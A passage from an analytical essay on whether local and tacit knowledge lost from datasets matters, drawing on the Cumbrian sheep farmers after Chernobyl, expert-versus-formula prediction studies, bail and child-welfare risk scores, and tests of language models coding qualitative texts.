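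Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains the reasoning behind the three weeks. Lambs excrete caesium so quickly that its concentration halves about every 12 days, which leaves about 30 per cent after 21 days. Even a lamb that started at 3,300 becquerels per kilogram would have ended up below the limit.

The calculation works only if the lamb stops eating caesium. The scientists assumed that it would, because they expected the soil to trap the caesium before it got into new grass. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne traced this expectation to research on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium chemically. Upland soils are acid and peaty, and caesium stays mobile in them, so plants took it up through their roots and the lambs ate it again. Researchers had studied how peat erodes and how deep substances sink into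 it, but not how chemically mobile those substances are. More measurements on clay would have made the forecast more precise, but it would still have been wrong for the uplands. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

The farmers could not have corrected this mistake, because they knew no more about caesium in peat than the scientists did. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had warned the government about the problem, but that the physical scientists who dominated the advisory system had ignored them. Wynne left whether they were right as a question for further research. If the ecologists were right, the scientists' worst error came from disregarding other scientists.

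The farmers did know how a hill farm works. Officials advised them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. But valley grass is scarce, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days", which would also harm the next year's lambs. One official mentioned straw as feed, which hill sheep won't eat.

The scientists also tested bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, by spreading it on fenced plots and measuring the sheep that grazed there. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition when fenced in, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists carried on, but later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

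The farmers said all of this clearly, in ordinary English, so it was not tacit in Polanyi's sense. They had learned it by word of mouth and apprenticeship, so no document contained it, and the officials gave it little weight when they heard it. One farmer complained that the officials "think a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". Wynne argues that each side recognised evidence only when it came in that side's own style.

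Deciding when to sell a lamb comes closer to tacit knowledge. Nisbet lists prices, pasture, disease, the condition of the ewes and the need for cash among the things a farmer weighs. A farmer could probably name them all but not give a formula for combining them.

The farmers also kept some opinions to themselves. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the nearby coast, where a fire in 1957 had spread radioactive material over much the same area. They would not say so to journalists, partly because relatives and neighbours worked at the complex. Wynne thought an attitude survey could easily have recorded them as "don't knows".

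The farmers were partly right about Sellafield. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 rises as a deposit ages. The scientists expected a ratio of about two to one for fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one for material from Sellafield, and they told the farmers that Chernobyl was clearly to blame. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire at Sellafield. The admission justified the farmers' distrust of official certainty, but it gave less support to one farmer's theory that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers had been contaminating the hills for years.

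The restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, and the last ended on 1 June 2012. Relations improved in the meantime. Farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them. They also came to trust scientists from a local institute who talked openly about uncertainty. Nisbet also gives much of the credit to standardised measurement. Sheep that passed a radiation check could go to market, which reassured shoppers. A new assessment later estimated that the people most exposed would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year from eating the lamb, well below the usual reference level of 1. The regulator discussed these findings with farmers and consulted the public before lifting the restrictions.

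One case can't show how often experts overlook something important. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that researchers came to favour cases in which local people understood local conditions better than experts did. Researchers who look for such cases will find them, but will learn little about how often local people are wrong.

Scholars disagree about what this case means. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans re-examined it with a theory that separates expertise from political rights and sometimes supports more public involvement in technical decisions, sometimes less. By this theory, the farmers deserved a hearing on the fence experiment because they were experts on sheep, a reason that would not apply to every member of the public. Wynne (2008) replied that Collins and Evans, among others, had misread him, and asked whether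 such disputes are about expertise at all or about what matters to the people involved.

### Scientists at the bench

Scientists have local and tacit knowledge too. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research in fields such as nuclear fusion, neuroscience and primate behaviour. They held the interviews at the researchers' benches where possible, asked how they used AI and what stopped them using it more, and had them sketch an ideal assistant. Most used AI at a desk for programming or planning, and little in the laboratory or the field. They worried about the consequences of errors, and some could not take a phone or laptop into the room where they worked. Many also doubted that AI could match the tacit knowledge of a human colleague.

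In the examples they gave, knowledge was missing for different reasons. A robotics researcher could not get useful help from ChatGPT with a faulty machine because "I can't really explain how the robot moves". A biochemist said that AI could not plan a whole experiment because it did not know the order in which she moved between rooms. She had just described that order to the interviewer, so the system lacked it only because nobody had provided it. A fusion scientist said that there was not always a clear right or wrong in judging whether data were good enough, which is a problem of interpretation.

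Documentation was a problem even without AI. Some laboratories had shelves of binders that often went unread, and one participant spoke of "tribal knowledge". Several wanted an assistant that would watch their work, take notes and warn the next person about a mistake. They wanted AI to reduce the loss of local knowledge, which critics expect it to increase.

The study is good evidence that these difficulties exist, but it can't show how common they are. The participants were mostly early in their careers, all worked in the United States or Western Europe, and probably agreed to take part because they were fairly open to AI. Hou and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that they watched simulated walk-throughs instead of the real procedures. They also did not test any AI system on the tasks. A scientist's claim that AI cannot do something is an informed opinion about the tools that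 scientist has tried, mostly chatbots. It helps explain why people don't use AI, but it is weak evidence about what AI can learn.

### Learning from examples instead of rules

The main objection to the premise comes from how machine learning works. Older programs needed someone to state the rules, so programmers could not automate a task if nobody could explain how people did it. In 2014 the economist David Autor called this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox", after Polanyi's remark in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell".

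Autor described two ways around the obstacle. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until rigid rules are enough, as they do in factories and warehouses. The fenced plots in Cumbria were a similar simplification, and the sheep did badly in them. Engineers can also have a program learn the pattern from many examples, but Autor doubted that this would be enough. An object is a chair partly because of its purpose, and a program trained only on pictures may not learn that chairs are meant for sitting.

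Results since then have favoured machine learning, at least for recognition. Phones now recognise their owners' faces, and Polanyi used face recognition as an example of a skill people cannot explain. A scientist whom Hou and colleagues interviewed could tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight and said that software was far from good enough for his data. In 2019 Daniel Schofield and colleagues reported that a program trained on years of video from one site in Guinea had identified 23 wild chimpanzees with about 92 per cent accuracy. The program had learned a skill that nobody could have written down as rules. On 100 still images it scored 84 per cent, against 42 per cent for people who knew the animals. Stills are a hard test for people, who normally also see how an animal moves, as Fuchs did with the film.

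Machines can also learn some collective knowledge. Collins's example was the rules of language, which no grammarian has stated in full. Language models write fluent English without a list of these rules.

Machine learning can therefore largely overcome one of the four reasons, that holders cannot articulate what they know, when the skill leaves a trace that someone can record, there are enough examples, and someone can tell good performances from bad. The bench scientists gave examples that fail these conditions, such as tasks that come up only once. Hou and colleagues mention fuel capsules that feel right or wrong through precision tools. A video would not capture that feel, but force sensors on the tools might, and the difficulty would then be an ordinary problem of missing data.

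The other reasons still apply. In 1986 no program could have learned how caesium behaves in peat from measurements made on clay. A program trained to tell winks from twitches needs labels from somebody who already knows the difference, and it will learn that person's mistakes too. The farmers had already put their warning about the fences into words, so the scientists didn't need machine learning and only had to act on it. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complained in 2021 that AI researchers had become so attached to learning from examples that they made systems learn even what people could have told the systems directly.

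AI that learns from examples can weaken people's control over knowledge they have chosen not to share. A craftsman can keep a technique from a rival who needs an explanation by declining to give one, but this protects him less against a company that films his hands and trains a robot on the recordings. Communities that claim the right to decide who may use their knowledge, including many Indigenous ones, face the same problem.

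## Whether contextual knowledge improves predictions and decisions

A single case like that of the Cumbrian farmers can't settle the critics' third premise, that the knowledge lost from datasets would improve conclusions or decisions. Testing it requires recording results over many cases, including those in which the person with local knowledge was wrong. Researchers have done this since the 1920s, and much of what they found counts against the critics.

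### Formulas against experts

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for every factor in his favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

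Burgess also compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, as Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for Burgess. When they expected a violation, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for Burgess. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for every man.

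The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed the roughly 20 existing studies that compared expert judgement with formulas based on how often each outcome had followed in the past. The task was to predict which of a short list of outcomes would occur, given a fixed body of information. In every study, the formula did at least as well as the experts. In several, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more, which suggests that extra knowledge doesn't always improve predictions.

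Two later reviews pooled many more studies. Recht reports that Grove and colleagues (2000) examined 136 comparisons. The formula was clearly better in 46 per cent and the experts in under 6 per cent, while the two were within about five percentage points of each other in 48 per cent. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) examined 48 comparisons, of which 52 per cent favoured the formula and 10 per cent the experts.

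Some psychologists thought the comparison was a mistake. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because his chance depends on the pattern of his own life. When doctors made similar complaints, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be useless too. Hill's reply also applies to the nurse who has visited the same household for years, because part of what she knows about it comes from having seen other households.

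Recht thinks the experts could hardly have won, because of how Meehl set up the contest. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 70 of them will stay out of trouble. A formula that predicts "no trouble" for all of them is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who knows that about 30 will get into trouble may try to pick them out, but if he has only the record to go by, he can do no better than chance. On average he will be right 58 times (49 of the 70 he clears and 9 of the 30 he suspects). Anyone who has the same information and is scored on the average over many cases does best by following past rates, provided the future resembles the past.

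This argument explains much of the record, but it doesn't cover experts who know something the formula lacks. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions, where nobody can list the possible answers in advance. He also accepted that a clinician might have to observe a patient and write down what she saw before a formula could use it. His result is about how to combine information and doesn't settle who should gather it.

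### The broken leg

Meehl's best-known example concerns a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays. A formula based on past Fridays predicts he will go this week. A colleague who knows the professor has just broken his leg will predict that he won't, and will almost certainly be right. Meehl agreed that people can notice such things and that the formulas of his day could not. But he wanted to hold people who overrule a formula to the same standard as the formula, by counting how often they are right.

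An invented example shows why he insisted on this. Over 1,000 Fridays, the formula always predicts that the professor will go to the cinema and is right 900 times. On ten of the 100 Fridays when he doesn't go, he has a broken leg. A colleague who overrules the formula only on those ten days is right 910 times. Another colleague also overrules it on 40 days when the professor has a cold or looks tired, but the professor still goes on 30 of those days. This second colleague gains ten correct predictions and loses 30, ending with 890, ten fewer than the formula.

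Both colleagues had accurate information that the formula did not use. A cold did lower the professor's chance of going, but only from 90 to 75 per cent, which was not enough to justify changing the prediction.

The premise therefore requires evidence that unrecorded facts affect the outcome, that people on the spot know those facts in time, and that they use them well. Most of the studies below support only one or two of these claims.

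### What a rich survey missed

Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well a good dataset can predict life outcomes. They used a study that has followed thousands of families in large US cities since the birth of a child around 2000. Its researchers had questioned parents, teachers and the children about subjects ranging from income to the neighbourhood, and had tested the children's cognitive development. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including their school grades. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for 2,121 families and tested the final predictions on 1,591 others.

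The data included 12,942 items for each family, collected by the time the child was nine. The best model for grades scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Across the six outcomes, the best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark. Most teams made errors on the same families, whatever method they used.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues went back to 40 of the families and conducted 114 interviews for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). They deliberately chose many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. The person who led each interview did not know how the child had done.

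| Child | Predicted grade average (1 to 4) | Actual average | What the data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | That term he did online school in the basement, where he played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt made up for her mother's dangerous life |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her mother ignored her, fought with her and sometimes threw her out |

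These omissions have different causes. Charles moved to the basement after the last data the teams could use were collected, so no teacher or neighbour could have reported the move when he was nine. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. Lola's relatives and neighbour were already looking after her, but nobody had recorded how much they did. The survey did ask Hennessey how close she felt to her mother. She chose "not very close", the most distant of four answers, but so did children whose relationships with their mothers were probably much better than hers.

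Lola's and Hennessey's cases support the claim that unrecorded context matters and that somebody knew it in time, but they also show how hard that context would be to collect. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have helped with many children, because a different circumstance mattered in each child's life. For one boy, it was a landlord who built him a gym in the basement.

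Adding a question for every such circumstance would also leave less data for estimating each quantity in a model. Even with only 1,000 items, a simple model that includes each item and each pair of items has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had 2,121 families to learn from. Better programs can reduce the errors that come from having too little data, but they can't get below the error floor.

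The interviews are weaker evidence that knowing these families would have led to better predictions. The families already knew how the children had done at school, which made it easy to find a cause. Nobody had asked Lola's grandparents, when she was nine, to predict her grades at 15. Other boys probably played video games in basements and got good grades.

### What long interviews add for a model

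An interview can record that someone has a helpful neighbour even if nobody thought to ask about neighbours, and a language model can read the transcript. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues tested how much this helps. They have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model.

An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and views on society and following up on their answers. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire about Americans' attitudes and circumstances. The researchers varied the information they gave a language model about each person and asked it to answer the survey as that person would. They removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. The participants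 retook the survey two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

| What the prediction used | Answers that matched the person's own (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7 |
| Demographic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4 |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3 |
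| The interview | 69.4 |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5 |

A model given only a person's demographic facts did little better than one that gave everybody the most common answer. Adding the interview improved the result by nine points. The interview was no better than the survey answers, but the two together predicted better than either alone, so they contained partly different information. Interviews helped more with questions about work, religion and class, while survey answers helped more with questions about attitudes.

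The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten, and evidence from which the model could infer it for about four in ten. For example, a person who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

Park and colleagues also tested the model with less information. When they removed a random 80 per cent of each interview, the model still matched 67.1 per cent of the answers. When they reduced the interviews to bullet points, which kept the facts but not the person's way of speaking, it matched 68.7 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from facts that fit in a list. This is encouraging for the use of interviews in prediction, but it doesn't show that the summaries kept everything of value. Summaries keep the kind of information that helps with fixed-answer questions, and a different test might have found a bigger loss.

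The interviews did not improve predictions of behaviour. The participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and the survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. People's accounts of themselves may be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake.

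Researchers who already have many people's answers to a question may not need interviews to predict how others would answer it. Park and colleagues trained a conventional program on demographic facts, survey answers and other participants' responses to the target question, and it scored 72.6 per cent without the interviews. A smaller language model, trained in the same way on interviews and surveys together, scored 75.2 per cent. The researchers did not report a version trained on surveys alone, so it is unclear how much the interviews contributed to that score.

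The study shows that qualitative material contains information that a model can use, although the simulated people were still less varied than the real ones. The model had to reproduce what people said at about the time of their interviews, whereas teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had to predict outcomes six years ahead.

### Judges who overrule the formula

Bail decisions provide the best evidence on how well people use information that a formula leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The law required the judges to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) low. A formula scored each defendant on age, criminal history and similar facts, and recommended release or detention.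 The judges could overrule it for any reason and did so in 18 per cent of cases.

It is hard to compare judges with the formula fairly, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Cases reached the judges on duty roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used the differences between judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released everyone below a given risk score. They then compared each judge with the formula at that judge's own release rate, so that strictness or leniency alone did not count against a judge.

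About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the formula when they overruled it. Their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides at random. About 10 per cent of the judges, or roughly six, did better than the formula.

The estimate depends on the method. If the researchers had ignored the random assignment and assumed the best or the worst about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent. But they got similar results from several ways of making the estimate and several definitions of misconduct.

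The better and worse judges used the facts in the formula in much the same way, and they overruled it about equally often and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The worse judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. After another defendant committed a serious violent offence while on release, the worse judges also became more likely to detain people whom the formula rated as low risk, even though that offence should hardly have changed the predictions for them.

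Critics can fairly object that these judges knew little about the defendants. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included the score as well as details such as the charges, whether the defendant was homeless and comments by a court officer. Hearings took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges seldom asked the defendant anything. A district nurse knows her patients far better. The study is therefore strong evidence that people with a few extra facts often misuse them, but weak evidence about people who have known someone closely for years.

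The study also gives the critics some support. The six or so better judges improved on the formula by using information it did not have. They were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court could hardly have identified them from their CVs, and would have needed to record each judge's overrides, as Meehl wanted.

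### Deciding which families to investigate

Child protection workers in the United States use similar scores when they decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They often write notes about the family too. *How to Train a Bad Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compared case notes with scores from a risk assessment form that more than 30 states have adopted, and found that the scores did not match the risk to families that workers who used the form had described in their notes. The comparison doesn't show whether the notes or the scores were more accurate.

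In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer program scores each reported child from government records, and workers then decide whether to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the program alone. After the county sent the researchers corrected data, their *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations.

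| | Black children investigated (%) | White children investigated (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the program | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |
| Workers using the program | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |
| The program alone (hypothetical) | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |

The workers kept the program from widening the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. The hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a high score would have led to more investigations of both races, and a higher overall rate can by itself widen the absolute gap. But the gap was also smaller in relative terms when workers decided. Black children were then 1.16 times as likely as white children to be investigated, compared with 1.36 times under the program.

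A smaller gap does not prove that decisions are better, since it could also come from missing children in danger. In the original data the program was right 51.0 per cent of the time and the workers 46.5 per cent, but in the corrected data the workers were ahead, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that it was impossible to tell from these figures which was more accurate. They also objected to the measure, because the workers were not trying to predict the outcomes that the program predicted, and because a decision to investigate can change what happens to the child.

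The workers had reasons for disagreeing with the program. In its summary of the study, GroupLens (2022), a research group at the University of Minnesota, describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. A prison term ten years earlier, the worker said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found the same kind of reasoning in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past. Eiermann and colleagues call this rationalising. It could be sound judgement or an excuse, and only what later happened to the children could show which.

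### A trial that measured harm to children

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022, and followed what happened to them. Teams of about five workers met to decide whether to investigate an allegation. For about half the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the household's past contact with child protection services. It did not use the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read out.

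In the February 2026 version of the paper, Grimon and Mills report that hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams could see the score. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a modest average effect that was barely statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not the method for combining them.

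The teams seem to have become better at judging cases on grounds other than the scores. They did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards children with high scores. Yet the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm, and investigators who visited a family were more likely to find an injured child, a rate that rose from 6 to 11 per cent.

The meeting notes may help explain how this happened. When teams could see the score, their notes more often mentioned brothers, sisters and custody, and used words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summed up the family's history, leaving workers freer to think about what had changed. The differences were only about four percentage points, so this explanation is plausible but far from certain. Nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those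 where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion took at least 15 minutes.

An earlier draft of the paper reported a highly statistically significant reduction in the differences in harm between groups such as low-income and better-off children. The researchers then found that a software command had given the wrong result, and the reduction is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

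This trial and the bail study conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they make different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had a formula with the formula alone, and most of the judges did worse than the formula. Grimon and Mills compared workers who had a formula with workers who had none, and the formula helped. Both results fit Meehl's view that formulas are useful.

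It is less clear whether the Colorado workers also beat the formula, because the law would not have let the county leave the decisions to a formula. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the formula. The workers who had the score did better than the formula, but under realistic assumptions the difference was too small to rule out chance.

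The workers had one great advantage over the bail judges because they always heard the allegation itself. State law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the child's score is therefore likely to be low, which makes such a call as decisive as a broken leg.

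## Whether language models can handle context

The Colorado program ignored the new allegations, but a language model could have processed a written record of each call. That ability is the main reason to doubt the critics' fourth premise, that language models do not solve the loss of context. Researchers have tested this ability mainly by having models sort passages of text into categories that people have defined.

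### Neighbouring words and the situation behind them

A language model revises each token's vector in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, the program scores how relevant each earlier word is to the current one. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a contribution from each earlier word to the current word's vector in proportion to its weight. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, the weight of word j is

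wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

so a word that scores a few points above the others gets most of the weight. Engineers call this procedure attention.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows the effect. Suppose the first number measures how closely a word relates to rivers and the second how closely it relates to money, and that "bank" always starts as (1, 1). In "The canoe hit the bank", "canoe" has a weight of 0.5 and contributes (4, 0), while the other words contribute nothing. The new vector for "bank" is (1, 1) + 0.5 × (4, 0) = (3, 1), which relates more to rivers than to money. In "She owed the bank", "owed" has the same weight and contributes (0, 4), so the vector becomes (1, 3), which relates more to money. Real models use vectors of thousands of numbers, most of which have no such simple meaning, and repeat the process through dozens of layers.

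A language model works only from the text in front of it and patterns in its training text, so the situation in which somebody spoke affects its output only if the words reflect that situation. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a raised thumb, which signals approval in Western countries but can express contempt in parts of the Middle East and Africa. If an interview transcript mentions the thumb but gives no clue to the country, a model can only fall back on the most common meaning in its training text. A human coder who was not at the interview has much the same problem, but the interviewer does not.

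Most tests leave the unrecorded part of the situation aside and measure what the model does with the words it gets.

### The case for description at scale

Kommers and colleagues argue that language models can restore lost context. They borrow the idea of legibility from Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, meaning that an institution can act only on information its records can hold. For example, a music-streaming service records how many clicks a listener makes before choosing a playlist but not whether the listener is working or entertaining friends, so its recommendations cannot take that into account.

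Kommers and colleagues think the usual remedy for such systems, a better metric, fails because a number is the wrong format for meaning, however well chosen. Anthropologists and historians already have a better format in thick description. Until recently, only trained people could write or interpret thick descriptions, and no health service could employ enough of them to describe all its patients. Language models can now do at least part of this writing and interpreting, so institutions no longer have to choose between scale and description.

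The paper lists five challenges for anyone who tries this:

- Context is open-ended, and adding fields for country, language and ethnicity would only bring back the standard form.
- An event can have several valid interpretations, and a system should keep them instead of settling on one.
- Descriptions need both the view of the people involved and the distance of an analyst. A gambler talks about hitting it big, where an AI researcher would talk about sparse rewards.
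- What an experience means to someone is a different question from how meaningful it was on a numerical scale.
- Meanings change, partly in response to the systems that record them.

Kommers and colleagues argue for a position without running experiments, and they leave open whether two conditions can be met. Models would have to produce descriptions about as good as those of human interpreters, and someone would have to put those descriptions into a form that a system can act on without losing what made them useful. Their proposal shows how hard the second condition is. Social scientists often analyse text by qualitative coding, in which they define what they are looking for and then label each passage. Kommers and colleagues want models to write the definitions as well as apply them, while professional coders check a sample. In their example, a researcher scores social media posts from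 0 to 3 for the punctuation habits of enraged people. The output is still a number, but anyone who doubts it can go back to the definition and the posts.

They also warn that the project might impose one cultural standard in a way that is harder to notice than a metric, and that if it worked well, a repressive state could use it to analyse its citizens' private lives. Neither risk affects the logic of the argument. The argument shows that large institutions no longer need to reduce everything to numbers before a computer can process it, but it doesn't show that models interpret what people write well enough to be worth using.

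### Seven models and 567 accounts of rituals

The most demanding test so far used ethnographies, the detailed accounts that anthropologists write after living among the people they study. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 567 excerpts describing rituals in 73 cultures. The models coded 121 features, such as whether a ritual was a funeral, whether people danced and how emotionally aroused they were. An expert had coded 115 of these features for an earlier project, and pairs of experts had coded the other six, which concerned people moving or singing in unison.

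Goodall and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, suppose 100 rituals involve dancing and a model reports dancing in 150, of which 51 are correct. Its precision is 0.34, its recall is 0.51 and its F1 is 0.41. The best model's average F1 across the 115 features was also 0.41, and the worst model's was 0.12.

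| Model | Developer | Average F1 on the 115 features |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 0.37 |
| Qwen 3 Instruct (4B) | Alibaba Cloud | Below 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct (3B) | Meta | Below 0.25 |

The seventh model, Perplexity Sonar, could search the web, but it received the ritual's name, the culture and the details of the source instead of the excerpt. It did no better than the other models. It did best on European texts, probably because the web has more background on Europe.

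The scores were much better than the 0.02 or so that a program would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The best models scored above 0.60 on explicit features, such as a ritual's purpose or whether people sang, but scores were below 0.30 on features that a reader has to infer, including psychological discomfort and the level of arousal. Longer excerpts led the models to report more features that weren't there.

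Some features were also hard for people. Goodall and colleagues measured agreement between the paired experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.92 for singing in unison and 0.25 for moving in unison in ways other than marching or dancing. Models generally did better on the features that people agreed about, so they conclude that human disagreement sets an approximate ceiling on model performance. For dancing in unison, the best model's F1 equalled the experts' kappa of 0.79, but for singing it reached only 0.75.

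That is weak evidence for a ceiling, because it rests on six features and compares two different measures. One person also coded nearly all of the 115 features, so a model lost marks whenever it chose a defensible reading that differed from that person's.

The researchers acknowledge that they gave the models short definitions, without the detailed instructions and worked examples that have helped in other studies. They also left out the strongest models of the time. Nano is the smallest member of the GPT-5 family, and the Qwen and Llama models are small enough to run on a good laptop. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, criticises testing an old or weak model and then drawing conclusions about language models in general. But it also points out that nobody knows whether a particular result would change with a newer model. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on ethnographic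 texts.

Even a perfect score would have measured only one use of context. Goodall and colleagues describe coding as extracting thin descriptions from thick ones. One of the best-known thick descriptions is Bronisław Malinowski's account of the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous seas in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. He showed that the objects brought achievement and social standing. A coder could correctly enter "endurance ordeal: present" without recording any of the reasons the islanders went.

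A model that codes rituals perfectly would therefore speed up the thinning that the critics complain about, though anthropologists who want to compare 73 cultures would still have good reason to use it. A model that codes poorly might still be useful, for example for finding every passage in a long monograph that bears on a question. The low scores on inferred features are the most relevant result for the critics, because they suggest that the models missed things an expert reader had worked out from the same page.

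### Newer models on other material

Newer and larger models have done much better on political texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one concept from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers and thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, decided whether the concept applied to each text. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the human coders about as often as the human coders agreed with one another. Models and people also tended to disagree about the same texts, and clearer instructions increased agreement among both.

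The results may differ from those of the ethnographic test because the models were newer, or because a yes-or-no decision about one political concept is easier than 115 judgements about an unfamiliar ritual. Only a retest could tell these explanations apart. The result still casts doubt on the usual practice of counting every disagreement with a human coder as the model's mistake.

To keep the comparison fair, Nakamura and colleagues did not let the human coders discuss difficult texts or look anything up. This was a sensible way to test whether models can follow written rules. But it also kept the coders from adding much of the context they could have, so the study can't show how the models would compare with coders who were free to use that context.

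*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 150 accounts of what people in a refugee camp still needed. Several models were about as reliable as experienced coders, but they varied in how well they recognised needs that people expressed indirectly, needs outside the set categories, and concerns about safety and discrimination. For example, a refugee who describes a clinic turning her away may be reporting discrimination without using the word. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for the organisation behind KoboToolbox, which offers AI-assisted coding.

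Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the refugees' accounts from outlines that specified the main need and the style of speech, because the researchers had ethical objections to reusing real interviews. The accounts do not describe a real camp, so a coder could not have drawn on knowledge of the place. The test therefore measures only how well models use context in a text. Real interviews, with their dialects and translation problems, would probably be harder.

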